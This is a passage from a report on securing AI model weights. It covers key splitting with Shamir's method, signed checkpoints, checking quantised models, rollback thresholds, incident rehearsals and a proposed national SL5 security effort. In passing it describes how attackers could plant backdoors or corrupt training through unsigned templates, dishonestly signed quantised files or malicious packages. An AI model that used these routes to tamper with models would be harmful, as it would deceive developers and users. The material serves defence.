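Thefts at different sites can be correlated too. If one administrator's account can fetch the shares from all three sites, a thief needs only that account. A 1% chance of losing control of the account would raise the risk of theft to about 1%, which is no better than keeping one full copy. Each site therefore needs a different administrator.

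The 1% and 5% are assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. But the advantage of splitting the key doesn't depend on the exact figures. If both risks were half as large, the chances of theft and loss with any two of three shares would each fall to about a quarter of their previous values.

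### How a key can be split

Shamir's method for requiring two shares to recover a key uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two shares reveal the key. One share reveals nothing, because the lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height.

Here is a small example with a key of 7. The developer chooses a random slope, say 4, and does the arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13:

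height = 7 + 4 × position (mod 13)

The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 2 and 6, and each site gets one of them. Someone with the first two can find the slope by subtracting 11 from 2, which gives −9, or 4 modulo 13. Subtracting the slope from 11 gives the key, 7. Someone with only the 11 can't rule out any key from 0 to 12, because some slope fits each of them. Real keys are far larger. To require three shares, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

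The developer can also issue new shares without changing the key, by choosing a new random slope. Shamir points out that old shares then can't be combined with new ones. If someone steals a share from one site in March and another site in September, and the developer issued new shares in June, the two stolen shares won't reveal the key.

Someone holding a share of the key could sabotage recovery by submitting a false share, which would produce the wrong key. Karnin and colleagues suggest detecting this with one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. The developer could run such a function on each share in advance, record the results, and check that a submitted share gives the same result before using it.

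These measures protect only stored weights. While a model is answering requests, its accelerators hold usable weights in memory, so a thief who reaches them there doesn't need the shares. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth among their most important projects. Either could make theft harder while the model is running, but wouldn't keep it running if the site lost power.

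### Signed checkpoints

A split key keeps weights secret and recoverable, but the developer also has to know that nobody has replaced them. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against someone swapping a model for a corrupted one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hash. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a kind of checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same result.
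2. Signature. A signing machine uses a private key to sign the hash, along with a record of the training step, code version and data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.
3. Separate custody. The developer keeps the signing key and the list of signed hashes on machines that the cluster's administrators don't control. Otherwise, an intruder could replace the checkpoint and sign the replacement.
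4. Check at load. Each time a machine loads the checkpoint, it recomputes the hash and refuses the file if the signature or the hash doesn't match.

Machines should also confirm that the checkpoint is the one they are supposed to load. An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so an intruder could quietly substitute it and undo weeks of training.

Developers already have software for much of this. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks models as they load into GPU memory. It argues that insider attacks, such as the one at ByteDance, make it necessary to check a model every time someone uses it. But the system copies the private signing key into GPU memory, and the paper assumes that the people and machines doing the signing are secure. The developer couldn't rely on that assumption if an intruder controlled the training cluster. It would be safer for the GPUs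 to compute the hash and a separate machine to sign it.

Checking large files can be quick. Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) reports verifying a 1-gibibyte file in 3.3 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 1.8 hours for two terabytes, but 2,048 servers could each hash their own part in about three seconds. A Merkle tree can then combine the results by hashing them in pairs until one hash is left. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU version was up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar tool that also records a hash whenever a training program saves a checkpoint.

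Companies may neglect the check at load more often than any other step, though a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but operators have to arrange the checks themselves when they download one.

### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a malicious package corrupts the training run on day 10, the signing machine will still sign a corrupted checkpoint on day 11.

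Banerjee and Aarne explain that hashes can't simply cover training as well, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving the full state at each step would let auditors trace every change, but a 54-day run with 20-second steps and two-terabyte snapshots would need about 470 petabytes of storage.

A signature covers only the files that someone signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and settings distributed with a model, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the weights, code and settings together, and checking all of them before use, would block the attack.

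Compression creates another gap. Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run, but the signature on the original doesn't cover the new file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of quantised models. None documented the process well enough for an outsider to repeat it with confidence.

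Signing the quantised file as well would prove who signed it, but a dishonest supplier could sign a backdoored version. A stronger check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai tried this on files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any files of the main type. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor.

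In one study, statistical tests meant to separate tampering from harmless differences between computers could miss changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and they failed to detect one targeted edit. A developer that quantises its own models can avoid this problem by recording every setting and repeating the conversion on a separate machine. However, if the original weights were corrupted, a correct conversion will reproduce the corruption.

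### One developer's plan

A hypothetical developer has 16,384 GPUs at one main site and one model in service. It is 20 days into a 54-day run to train its next model. It starts by listing its assets and deciding how much loss it can tolerate from theft and from disruption.

| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Less than a 0.1% chance a year | No unapproved version may load | Less than a 2% chance a year of permanent loss |
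| Checkpoints | Same as finished weights | Clean copies going back 30 days | At most one day of work lost |
| Training data | Strict limits for private data, none for public text | Every change traced to a person | Restored within a week |
| Training code and signing keys | Access only for named staff | Two people approve each change | Restored within a day |
| Main cluster | Covered by the rows above | Altered firmware found before each job starts | Training resumes within 60 days |

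How much disruption a developer can tolerate depends partly on its rivals. Thiergart argued that once AI systems do much of AI research, a leading project that suffers sabotage might never catch up. She said nobody knows whether the tolerable delay would be days, weeks or months. A developer that expects such a race should set a limit much shorter than 60 days.

Next, the developer chooses controls. One full copy of the finished weights would exceed both limits, and three full copies would keep the risk of loss low enough but not the risk of theft. Splitting the key so that any two of three sites can restore it meets both limits, with a 0.03% chance of theft and a 1.7% chance of loss. The developer chooses sites in different regions and gives each its own administrator.

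It sends one signed, encrypted checkpoint a day to write-once storage at the other sites and keeps each for at least 30 days. It also keeps a second copy of its training data elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne suggest rehashing such copies regularly, which would show whether anyone had changed them since the last check.

The limit for the main cluster is the hardest to meet. Backups won't restart training within 60 days if a destroyed power transformer takes a year to replace. The developer has to buy a spare, reserve computing elsewhere or accept a longer outage. If it can't afford the first two, it should set a realistic limit so that customers and investors don't rely on a promise it can't keep.

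### Rehearsing a suspected case

The response plans FAI recommends are cheap to write. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked such plans third for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important projects. But people have to try a plan to find its mistakes.

The developer rehearses a case in which a separate test machine measures a higher loss for yesterday's checkpoint than the training log shows. Before reinstalling anything, staff copy the logs and the memory of suspect servers. They stop all deletion of old checkpoints. They discuss the case on a separate messaging system, since an intruder might be reading the usual one.

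Then they check the checkpoint's signature:

- If the check fails, someone has changed or replaced the file since the developer signed it. The team loads the latest checkpoint that passes and looks for whoever had access to the storage.
- If the check passes, the file is the one that the developer signed. The fault may lie in the training run, the log or the test machine, so the team repeats some training steps on separate equipment.

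The team also has to ask whether the intruder stole anything. Anyone who could replace a checkpoint may also have been able to read it, and an obvious act of sabotage could distract staff from a theft. Cutting the site's outside connections would keep more data from leaving, but it would also stop the daily backups and lock out engineers working remotely. The plan should specify who can make that decision at night.

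The reasons to pause training during the investigation are to preserve evidence and to stop an intruder who may still be active. But an idle cluster costs about $33,000 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour, and continuing wastes no more computing than pausing. If the run turns out to be corrupted, the developer loses the same hours either way, and if it is clean, the work is useful. It may be reasonable to continue if the team has copied the evidence and the clean checkpoints are out of the intruder's reach.

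A rehearsal should end with a real restoration. Two sites supply their shares of the key, and staff load a checkpoint onto clean machines and train for a few steps. They may discover that one site has lost its share or that the loading software no longer accepts an old file.

Staff should also time each stage of recovery. Suppose that noticing the problem takes five days, deciding what to do takes one day and restoring takes four hours. Faster storage that halves the restoration time would save only two hours out of more than six days, so the developer should spend the money on detection instead.

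Some tests can run without warning. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether data filters catch them. The developer could similarly offer a harmless altered checkpoint to a test server and see whether the server refuses it.

### Deciding when to roll back

The investigation may end without a clear answer. Suppose that on day 20 the last checkpoint everyone trusts is from day 15. Rolling back costs five days of training. If the developer continues and later finds that the run was corrupted, it will have wasted all 39 days from day 15 to day 54. Let p be the chance that the run is corrupted. Rolling back is worthwhile if

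p × 39 > 5

or if p is above about 13%. The developer doesn't need to be sure, or even to think tampering is likely.

A planted backdoor could do far more harm than wasted computer time. If it would cause damage equivalent to losing 390 days of training, the developer should roll back once the probability of a backdoor reaches just 1.3%. The threshold would be much higher for a mild loss of capability that the developer could tolerate.

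Waiting increases the amount of training lost in a rollback. By day 25, rolling back would lose ten days of training, and the threshold would rise to 26%. Managers may then find reasons to doubt the evidence because they don't want to lose the work. Agreeing on a threshold before the run starts would make that less likely.

Rolling back works only if the developer has removed the cause. If the malicious package is still installed, it will corrupt the ten days of training again when the developer repeats them. The signed records can help find the cause because they show which code and data went into each checkpoint. If the trouble started just after a package update, the developer can remove the package and go back to the last checkpoint before the update.

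### The proposed SL5 sprint

Some measures cost more than one developer can pay. In an essay for a collection of policy proposals published by IFP, a US think tank, Nevo calls for a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 protection possible. The White House would coordinate the effort, and several agencies would carry it out.

| Area | Proposed work |
|---|---|
| Software | Tools to audit AI companies' code, replace insecure parts and prove mathematically that programs have certain security properties |
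| Hardware | Tamper-resistant components, confidential computing, and a map of suppliers and shipping routes |
| Staff | Better screening, tighter access controls and possibly protection for key employees |
| Buildings | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centres |
| Operations | Attack exercises every three months, and intelligence on plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems |

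The government would own the full-scale data centres and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo says the data centres would need "tens of billions in funding". The essay gives no budget for the rest of the sprint, so outsiders can't judge whether the whole sprint would be good value or how the money would be divided between preventing theft and preventing disruption.

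Nevo also doesn't say how many sites the money would pay for, or whether one could take over if another went down. Even $20 billion would pay for ten sites like the $2 billion one that Harris and Harris describe, though each SL5 site would presumably cost much more. If the government built only one site, it might protect the weights very well and still lose most of its secure computing in a single attack.

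The pilot sites would run finished models but not train large ones. They would let the government test security equipment before paying for full-scale construction, and in an emergency they could house models that turn out to be strategically important after training. But the government would learn little from them about recovering an interrupted training run. Moving a model to a secure site also wouldn't undo any earlier theft or tampering.

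Nevo wants the sprint to produce tools that the country could use quickly if it needed them, without forcing companies to adopt them now. This avoids slowing AI development over a threat that may not materialise. This approach works better for software and screening procedures than for buildings, which are only useful in an emergency if they already exist.

The attack exercises could start much sooner. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would try to break into important AI systems using zero-day exploits, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords, and companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. To test for disruption as well as theft, the teams should sometimes try to delete checkpoints or cut the power, in addition to stealing weights. They would need to practice the disruptive attacks on spare equipment or a pilot site first, because a realistic attack on a working cluster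 could cause a real outage.
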